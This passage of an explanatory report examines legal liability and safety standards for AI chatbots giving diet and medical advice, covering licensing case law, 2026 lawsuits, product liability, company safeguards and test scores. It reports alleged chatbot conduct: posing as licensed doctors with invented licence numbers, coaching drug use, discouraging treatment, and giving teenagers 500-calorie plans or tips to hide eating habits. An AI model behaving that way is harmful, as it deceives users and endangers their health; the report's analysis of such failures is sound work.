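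Diet coaching is also almost entirely conversation, so Florida would now find it harder to describe Del Castillo's advice as conduct rather than speech. But the court did not overrule her case. Florida's law restricts who may give paid advice but does not favour one opinion about food over another. The court also noted that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with qualifications. Justice Elena Kagan wrote separately that a law regulating the content of speech without favouring a viewpoint would raise a harder question.

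Brett Ewer, a lobbyist for the fitness company CrossFit, argues in a column reposted by QOSHE as *Occupational licensing has a First Amendment problem* (2026) that dietetics licensing is among the most vulnerable to First Amendment challenges. Ewer notes that selling an individual meal plan without a licence could be a felony in Illinois, and expects that states will have to satisfy strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, which few laws survive. That goes further than the ruling, which concerned viewpoint discrimination. Ewer accepts that laws are easier to defend if they cover only the treatment of a diagnosed condition under a doctor's supervision.

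The government lost an early case applying *Chiles* even though the court used a less demanding test. In June 2026 a federal judge ruled that the District of Columbia could not require Elizabeth Brokamp, a counsellor licensed in Virginia, to get a second licence before treating its residents by video. NASW's *Federal Court Applies Chiles v. Salazar to Teletherapy Licensing Challenge* stresses that the decision is narrow. Brokamp was already licensed and experienced, whereas Del Castillo had no licence.

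The Supreme Court also declined in April 2026 to hear two other licensing cases, both about mapping businesses, according to Suderman (2026). Such a refusal doesn't show what the justices think of the laws involved.

Malpractice claims should survive the ruling, because the majority distinguished them from Colorado's ban on the ground that a patient has to prove that a breach of duty caused an injury. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson warned in her dissent that care consisting only of speech might escape malpractice law as well as licensing, CAFE reports. If courts do weaken licensing, lawsuits after an injury will become more important for both dietitians' clients and chatbot users.

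Chatbot companies may also argue that the First Amendment protects their programs' answers. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that a judge rejected that argument in an earlier suit against Character.AI, a site where users talk to AI characters, and let most of the family's claims proceed. *Chiles* concerned a human speaker and doesn't settle the question.

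### The lawsuits of 2026

None of these cases concerns a diet or exercise plan, but their legal theories could apply to one. The claims in these cases are allegations, and no court appears to have decided whether they are true.

| Case | What the chatbot allegedly did | Legal theories reported |
|---|---|---|
| Nelson's parents v. OpenAI (May) | Recommended a fatal combination of drugs | Defective design, failure to warn, negligence, wrongful death, unfair competition, implying a medical licence |
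| Pennsylvania v. Character.AI (May) | Posed as a licensed doctor | Falsely claiming a medical licence |
| Winters v. OpenAI (July) | Discouraged treatment before a blood clot in the lungs | Negligence, unlicensed practice of medicine |
| Parents of a woman with epilepsy v. OpenAI (October) | Wrote a schedule for reducing her medication | Unlicensed practice of medicine |

Sam Nelson died in May 2025, aged 19. His parents are suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him to take Xanax for nausea caused by kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects, according to Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026). They allege that ChatGPT at first refused to discuss drug use but began coaching him in 2024, after a model update. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) identifies the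 model as GPT-4o. The parents want damages and an order for OpenAI to pause its healthcare products.

One of their claims relies on a California rule, apparently AB 489, that bars AI from appearing to give a licensed professional's medical advice. Nelson died more than seven months before that law took effect, so the claim may be more useful for changing ChatGPT now than for winning damages over his death.

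Pennsylvania's case depends heavily on a false licence number given by a Character.AI chatbot. White (2026) reports in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* that chatbots on five other sites also gave false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers when a journalist prompted them. A chatbot that invented a dietitian's registration number would raise a similar issue.

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, claims that ChatGPT discouraged him from getting treatment before a near-fatal pulmonary embolism (CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*). In the epilepsy case, the parents allege that ChatGPT effectively practised medicine by planning how their daughter should reduce the drug keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). David Rosenthal of Washington state makes a related claim about ChatGPT's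 help choosing and dosing medicines (CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*).

Plaintiffs would find it harder to argue unlicensed practice over food advice than over a schedule for stopping an epilepsy drug, which looks like medicine. Websites, books and relatives all offer weight-loss menus, and California required no licence for Del Castillo's coaching. The argument would be stronger if a chatbot changed the diet of someone with kidney failure.

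Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed in June 2026, is the closest case to one about eating, though it covers much more. AFP reports that the attorney general cited tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which ChatGPT reportedly told a supposed teenager how to hide eating habits from relatives. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general alleged that AI companies' chatbots had normalised eating disorders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*.

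### Negligence, defects and misleading marketing

Negligence is the most natural claim against a chatbot company. The user would argue that a careful company would have made its chatbot ask about illnesses and eating behaviour before setting a calorie target. A dietitian's duty to a client is well established, but courts haven't settled what a company owes a general chatbot's users or what standard of care applies. A judge could compare the chatbot with a dietitian, a diet book or other chatbots, and each comparison would lead to a different result.

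Product liability focuses on the product instead of the company's conduct. A design can be defective if a safer alternative was practical, and here that could be adding a short set of screening questions. The company can reply that a meal plan is information, not a product, and past US cases support that argument. In *Smith v. Linn* (1989), a Pennsylvania court refused to hold a publisher liable for a woman's death from complications of a diet in one of its books. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court ruled for the publisher of a mushroom guide after two readers picked and ate poisonous mushrooms.

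A book's publisher can't know that a particular reader has diabetes, but a chatbot can collect that information, store it and adjust the menu. A user could therefore argue that the software is defective in how it collects and uses information, regardless of what is on the menu.

Consumer protection law covers misleading claims and unfair business practices, and a state can often enforce it without proving that a particular plan injured someone. In the *Complaint* (2026), Florida's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as a way to manage health care without disclosing in those advertisements that it can be wrong. The complaint also cites OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's description of GPT-5 as a team of experts with doctorates. The ten counts include negligence and strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings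 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

AFP reports that Florida is seeking penalties of $10,000 per violation. Such penalties can change a company's behaviour, but they usually go to the state, so an injured user may still need to sue for compensation.

### Do disclaimers protect the company?

OpenAI responded to the Nelson suit by saying that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care and that the version he used is no longer available. A disclaimer can help a company show that the user knew the advice might be wrong. It is less convincing when the same answer sets a personal dose or calorie target. Winters alleges that ChatGPT first told him to see a physician but dropped this advice in later conversations, according to EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers*.

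A specific warning, such as "Don't follow this plan if you've ever had an eating disorder", is more useful than a general one because it identifies the danger, though someone who doesn't believe they are ill would ignore it. Terms of service may also limit damages or require arbitration, a private alternative to court. Whether a court enforces these terms after a serious injury depends on the state, the wording and the user's age.

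### Proving that the plan caused the harm

In a civil case, the user usually has to show that the plan was more likely than not a cause of the injury. This can be difficult when the user was already ill. Suppose researchers knew how often similar people ended up in hospital with and without the plan. If the plan never prevented an admission, the chance that it caused a particular one would be:

probability of causation = (risk with the plan − risk without it) ÷ risk with the plan

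If a plan raised the risk of harm from 20 to 30 percent, the probability that it caused a particular person's harm would be 10 ÷ 30, or 33 percent, and that person's claim would fail on these figures alone. If it raised the risk from 10 to 30 percent, the probability would be 67 percent. The plan has to more than double the risk for the probability to pass 50 percent. No study provides such figures for chatbot diet plans, so a court would rely on expert opinion and on details such as when the person began to lose weight.

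A saved conversation can show exactly what the user disclosed and what the chatbot recommended, so it is better evidence than two people's memories of a consultation. Without that record, it may be impossible to prove that the advice led to the harm, as in the case of the man poisoned by sodium bromide.

### Medical device rules

Most diet and fitness chatbots avoid the rules for medical devices. US law excludes software from these rules if it encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to treating or preventing disease. In guidance reissued in January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also says it doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against low-risk general wellness products, such as those for managing weight or improving fitness.

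A company that says its program treats obesity or an eating disorder is making a medical claim and can't rely on the FDA's wellness policy. The same menu generator could therefore face different rules depending on how its maker describes it. A company whose program falls outside the device rules avoids FDA review but can still be sued for negligence.

Whether EU law treats software as a medical device also depends largely on the maker's stated purpose. Software for lifestyle and wellbeing does not count, but software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually does, and most of it needs an independent assessment before sale. An app that adjusts meals to treat diabetes would probably qualify, while a general chatbot asked to do the same might not.

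### The new EU Product Liability Directive

European users may soon have a clearer route to compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the company was careless. Member states have to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026.

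Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Compensation covers medically recognised psychological harm as well as physical injury. The maker of the app and the supplier of a defective component, such as the app's AI model, can both be liable, and neither can use a disclaimer to exclude liability to the injured person.

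The directive doesn't treat information itself as a product, so the argument about diet books could come up again. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's highest court held that a newspaper wasn't liable for a health column that mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot company could compare its meal plans to that column. The user could reply that software that sets a calorie target without screening the user is itself defective. Courts haven't yet decided between these arguments.

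### A user with undisclosed anorexia

In a hypothetical case, a 24-year-old woman in Florida has atypical anorexia: she restricts her food severely but isn't underweight. She pays for a diet app built on another company's model. The app collects her age, height, weight and goal, but nothing about her eating behaviour, and generates a 1,200-calorie plan. She eats even less than the plan allows, and ten weeks later she is in hospital with a dangerously slow pulse.

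If a dietitian had written the plan without asking about restriction or past weight loss, she would have a good argument that the dietitian breached a duty of care. If the dietitian had asked but she had denied any problem, and nothing else suggested one, the dietitian would probably have met that duty. Either way, she would have to prove that the plan contributed to her admission.

Her position against the app company is weaker:

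| Route | Her best argument | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed practice | The app sold her individual nutrition advice | Florida's exemption covers weight-loss advice to someone not under a doctor's care |
| Negligence | The company could foresee that some users have eating disorders and didn't ask | The company's duty is unsettled, and she was already restricting her food |
| Product liability | Screening questions were a practical, safer design | The company will argue that the plan is information |
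| Consumer protection | The company advertised plans as safe or professionally assessed | She has little to argue if it made no such claim |

The company would also blame her for hiding the illness and eating less than the plan allowed. In Florida, someone more than half to blame for their own injury usually recovers nothing in a negligence case. Her lawyer could answer that she hid nothing, because the app never asked, and that secrecy and restriction are symptoms of the illness. US courts generally hold that a careless defendant must pay for the full injury even if the victim was unusually vulnerable. That rule would help her only after she had proved negligence and causation.

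The model developer would be harder to hold accountable, since the app company chose the questions and instructions. That would change if she had used the developer's own chatbot and told it in an earlier conversation that she made herself vomit. If the chatbot had stored this and still set a calorie limit, the developer could hardly argue that she had concealed her illness.

A clinic that gave a patient the app would be easier to sue, because it would owe her a duty of care and its staff should have assessed her first. If her record showed fainting or rapid weight loss and nobody checked it, the clinic would be in much the same position as a careless dietitian, and its insurer would probably pay.

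On the original facts, in Florida, she would probably recover nothing. If she lived in an EU country and the app came onto the market in January 2027, she wouldn't need to prove that its maker was careless, and a court could order the company to hand over its safety tests.

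## What standards exist for the AI tools themselves?

No published standard appears to require a chatbot to assess someone before it writes them a diet plan. Professional bodies have issued guidance on AI, but it is for dietitians who use AI in their work. Chatbot companies set and test their own rules, which deal mainly with clearly harmful content. Someone who uses a chatbot without a dietitian has only those rules and the general law to rely on.

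### Guidance for dietitians who use AI

In April 2026, a joint task force of the Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics and the American Society for Nutrition released Murofushi, Thomas and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Resource Guide*. According to the American Society for Nutrition, the guide advises nutrition professionals to find out how a tool works, where its data come from, whether anyone has reviewed it for bias, and whether it fits their ethical guidelines and professional standards. A dietitian choosing a menu generator might ask which food database it uses and whether the maker tested it on the dishes their clients eat.

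The AI resource guide from the Academy and ASN joint task force advises professionals and places no duty on the companies that make the tools. The Academy calls it a starting point in *Academy and ASN Joint Task Force Publishes Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Resource Guide* (2026). The task force plans a second publication on problems in particular areas of nutrition.

Dietitians in British Columbia have more detailed advice from their regulator, the College of Health and Care Professionals of British Columbia (CHCPBC). Its *Artificial Intelligence Q&A* (2024) lets them use AI to analyse diets, draft meal plans, monitor clients and flag interactions between foods and medicines. They must check the results and remain responsible for the care. They should ask the AI for references and judge whether these are relevant and current. The regulator warns that AI can make dietitians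 feel competent outside their scope of practice, weaken their skills, expose clients' private information and leave important details out of records.

The regulator, CHCPBC, later retired a second document, its *Artificial Intelligence Resource* (2025). The resource no longer counts as a standard or guidance under the province's health professions law, but dietitians may still consult it as general information until a replacement appears.

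Other countries offer less guidance. Dietitians Australia lists checking advice from apps and wearables against research as one of the tasks of dietitians who work in digital health. The British Dietetic Association (BDA) has an AI policy, but it covers the association's own staff and systems, not dietetic practice.

None of these documents covers people who ask a chatbot for a diet. Nutrition Insight's *World's first AI chatbot safety guide underway for people seeking health* describes a guide for them, The Health Chatbot Users' Guide, which was still in preparation. Such a guide could teach people to mention their illnesses and medicines, but it can't make a chatbot ask about them.

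### Company rules on eating and teenagers

Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* state that Gemini should not give instructions for self-harm, which Google says includes eating disorders. For minors, Google also restricts content that promotes disordered eating or dangerous exercise, according to its *A roadmap for safer generative AI for young people*. Separate programs called classifiers check for messages that might break the rules, and can block the reply or trigger a safer one.

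OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. It places users in this version automatically if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if its system estimates they are under 18. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) lists eating disorders among the subjects with extra protections. Parents with accounts linked to their child's can receive safety notifications in some high-risk situations, and OpenAI is adding notifications about eating disorders. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* notes that the safeguards make ChatGPT handle unhealthy dieting more cautiously but can't guarantee that every response will be appropriate.

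An outside reviewer, Common Sense Media, rated both the teenage and under-13 versions of Google's Gemini "High Risk" in *Google’s Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025). Its *Gemini with Teen Protections* found that the teenage version responded well to obviously worrying prompts but quickly failed in longer conversations and with subtler requests. Google has released newer models since that review.

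These rules bind only the companies that wrote them, and those companies can change them. They also leave out the most common risk. A 1,200-calorie plan for an adult who hasn't mentioned her anorexia would probably break none of the rules, because it looks like ordinary weight-loss advice.

### How the companies test their models

Independent tests of eating disorder advice don't appear to cover the newest models, but OpenAI now publishes its own results for teenagers in system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives the scores below, which I have converted to percentages.

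| Test category | GPT-5.5 Instant (June 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders | 63.5% | 80.8% |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 72.5% | 86.5% |
| Gore | 83.2% | 87.2% |
| Emotional reliance | 93.7% | 92.1% |
| Sexual content | 96.2% | 97.1% |
| Self-harm | 97.7% | 98.7% |

Higher scores are better, and eating disorders had the lowest score for both models. OpenAI built the tests from difficult cases, so the results don't mean that a fifth of ordinary answers to teenagers about eating are unsafe. The improvement is also uncertain, because OpenAI reports no statistically significant differences from the earlier models. If that applies to eating disorders, the test probably used about 50 conversations or fewer, since a 17-point rise would be significant in a larger set.

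OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six categories, with some of its largest gains on eating disorders.

The August tests have no separate eating disorder category for adults. OpenAI also ran long simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, but none specifically about eating disorders. Long conversations matter here because a diet can become harmful through many small changes.

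Anthropic began testing its models on disordered eating separately from suicide and self-harm with its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Section 8*, an online summary of the card's appendix. The model responded harmlessly to 97.84 percent of clearly harmful requests, but that figure combines all subjects.

A model's safety also depends on the product that uses it. Anthropic found in testing that the safety instructions on its own website improved Claude Mythos 5.1's handling of harmful requests. A diet app that uses a company's model without similar instructions may therefore be less safe than the company's own chatbot.

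In *GPT-5.6*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly run their detailed tests on their own models. He suggests that they test each other's, which would make the scores comparable. For now, nobody can tell from the published figures whether ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini gives the safest answers about eating.

### Health and food benchmarks

The main health test in OpenAI's system cards is HealthBench, a set of health conversations with marking criteria written by doctors. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.0 out of 100 in August 2026, compared with 51.4 for GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI adjusts the scores for length because longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria. Before the adjustment, the scores were 52.1 and 50.9, so two-thirds of the improvement came from shorter answers. Shorter answers help readers, but in diet advice they can omit a necessary warning.

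HealthBench rewards models for seeking missing information and recognising emergencies, both relevant to diet advice. But OpenAI's August card gives no separate score for either skill or for nutrition, so a model could improve overall while its meal plans got no better.

Luo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Cooking Up Risks*, tested 12 models on malicious questions about food handling. When the questions were plainly worded, the models gave unsafe answers 11.62 percent of the time on average. The benchmark covers hazards such as contamination and poor storage, so a good score is not evidence that a model recommends suitable diets.

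### The dietitian's duties compared

The table shows how far three of these documents cover a dietitian's main duties. "In part" means the document covers only some people or some aspects of the duty.

| Duty | CHCPBC's 2024 Q&A | OpenAI's teenage safeguards | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the person | Yes | In part: age and warning signs | In part: seeking missing information |
| Stay within scope | Yes | In part: limits on risky subjects | No |
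| Keep within intake ranges | In part: plans must reflect evidence | No | No separate score |
| Refer | No | In part: encourages contact with trusted people | In part: emergencies |
| Follow up | Yes | In part: some notifications to parents | No |
| Keep records | Yes | No | No |
| Answer for errors | Yes | No | No |

The Q&A covers the most duties because it applies to dietitians. Their general standards also fill its gap on referral. The joint US guide likewise refers professionals to their existing standards. Google's rules and Anthropic's tests mainly concern harmful content, so they relate more to scope than to the other duties.

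### Screening questions before a plan

A chatbot could ask about age, pregnancy, illnesses, medicines, recent weight change and eating behaviour before it sets a calorie target. The evidence that this would work is indirect. Clinicians and trainers already use short questionnaires to find people who need a fuller assessment. In the kidney stone test of GPT-5.1, structured instructions made the advice fit the urine results better, but the researchers had supplied all the facts. No one has tested whether users would answer a chatbot honestly, or whether fewer would be harmed.

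Answering the questions would take most users a minute or two and would give a company sensitive information about them. Some would find questions about vomiting intrusive and switch to a chatbot without them. Developers could limit the questions to users who request personal plans.

An outsider can easily check whether a chatbot asks screening questions, but few bodies could make its developer include them. Dietetic regulators have no authority over software companies, and the FDA doesn't intend to apply device rules to low-risk wellness products. A state legislature could require screening, and a clinic could insist on it before offering an app to patients.

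### Calculated totals and energy floors

The best-supported proposal is to have ordinary software calculate a menu's nutrients from a food database. *Nutrient-Aware Personalized Meal Recommendation Using Structured Food Knowledge and Constraint Verification* cites research by Papastratis and colleagues in which systems that combined generative models with nutrition databases met nutrient targets better than language models alone. Izzard and colleagues' tests on single ingredients, which added consistency checks and web data, also support this approach.

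Users would lose little, though they might have to specify portions and cooking fat, and databases still lack many dishes from some cuisines. Consumer protection agencies could recalculate a sample of menus and act against a company that advertised accurate totals but didn't provide them.

An energy floor would stop a chatbot from giving diet plans below a set number of calories unless a professional was supervising. It would catch some extreme failures. In a 2025 test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, ChatGPT gave 500-calorie diet plans to researchers posing as 13-year-olds, according to Particle.news' *New Report Finds ChatGPT Gave Teens Dangerous Self-Harm and Eating-Disorder Advice*. The floor would have to apply to the plan's calculated total, because the total the chatbot states can be too high.

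A single floor suits some people much better than others. Suppose it is 1,200 calories. The National Academies' equation for low-active women gives these results:

| Woman | Predicted need | Largest cut the floor allows |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22, 165 cm, 63 kg | 2,275 | 1,075 (47%) |
| Aged 75, 150 cm, 45 kg | 1,586 | 386 (24%) |

The younger woman could still get a plan with barely half the energy she needs. Limiting the size of the cut would protect her better, but that limit depends on an uncertain prediction. Someone with anorexia might treat a published floor as a target. A patient recovering from stomach surgery may need to eat fewer than 1,200 calories for a while, so the chatbot would need a way to handle diets set by a clinician.

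Energy floors would be easy to enforce once a regulator had the power, because inspectors could request plans and add up the calories.

### Referral triggers

A referral trigger is a rule that makes the chatbot recommend professional care when a user mentions something dangerous, such as fainting, chest pain or rapid weight loss. This is hard to get right. Soon after ChatGPT Health launched in January 2026, a study led by Mount Sinai, a New York health system, tested it on 60 scenarios written by clinicians. Particle.news' *First Independent Study Finds Safety Gaps in ChatGPT Health Triage* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of more than half of the emergencies and misclassified 35 percent of the non-urgent cases.

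The scenarios covered medicine in general, so error rates for diet questions could differ. Fixed rules for a short list of symptoms might be more reliable than leaving each decision to the model, but they can miss symptoms that users describe in unfamiliar ways.

Too many referrals take up users' time and money, and may teach them to ignore the warnings. Notifying parents could get teenagers help early, but fear of this could also stop teenagers from asking for it. Clinics can set triggers for the tools they offer and have staff respond. With a general chatbot, the company sets the triggers and the user decides whether to act on them.

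### Incident reports

Companies could also be required to report serious harm linked to their chatbots' advice, as drug makers report suspected side effects. A useful report would include the conversation, the model version, the person's relevant illnesses and the outcome. In the bromide poisoning case, the doctors had no record of the patient's conversation with the chatbot.

Incident reports, like published case reports, can reveal a danger that tests missed, but they can't show how common it is. Incident reporting requires nothing of most users, but those who report harm may have to share private conversations.

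In their letter, the Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics and the American Society for Nutrition also asked the US health department to consider having developers of clinical AI disclose how they validate and monitor their tools, and to fund monitoring after release. Those requests concern clinical tools, so a reporting duty for general chatbots would probably need a new law. Dietitians and hospitals could start a voluntary register sooner, but it would miss people who never seek care.
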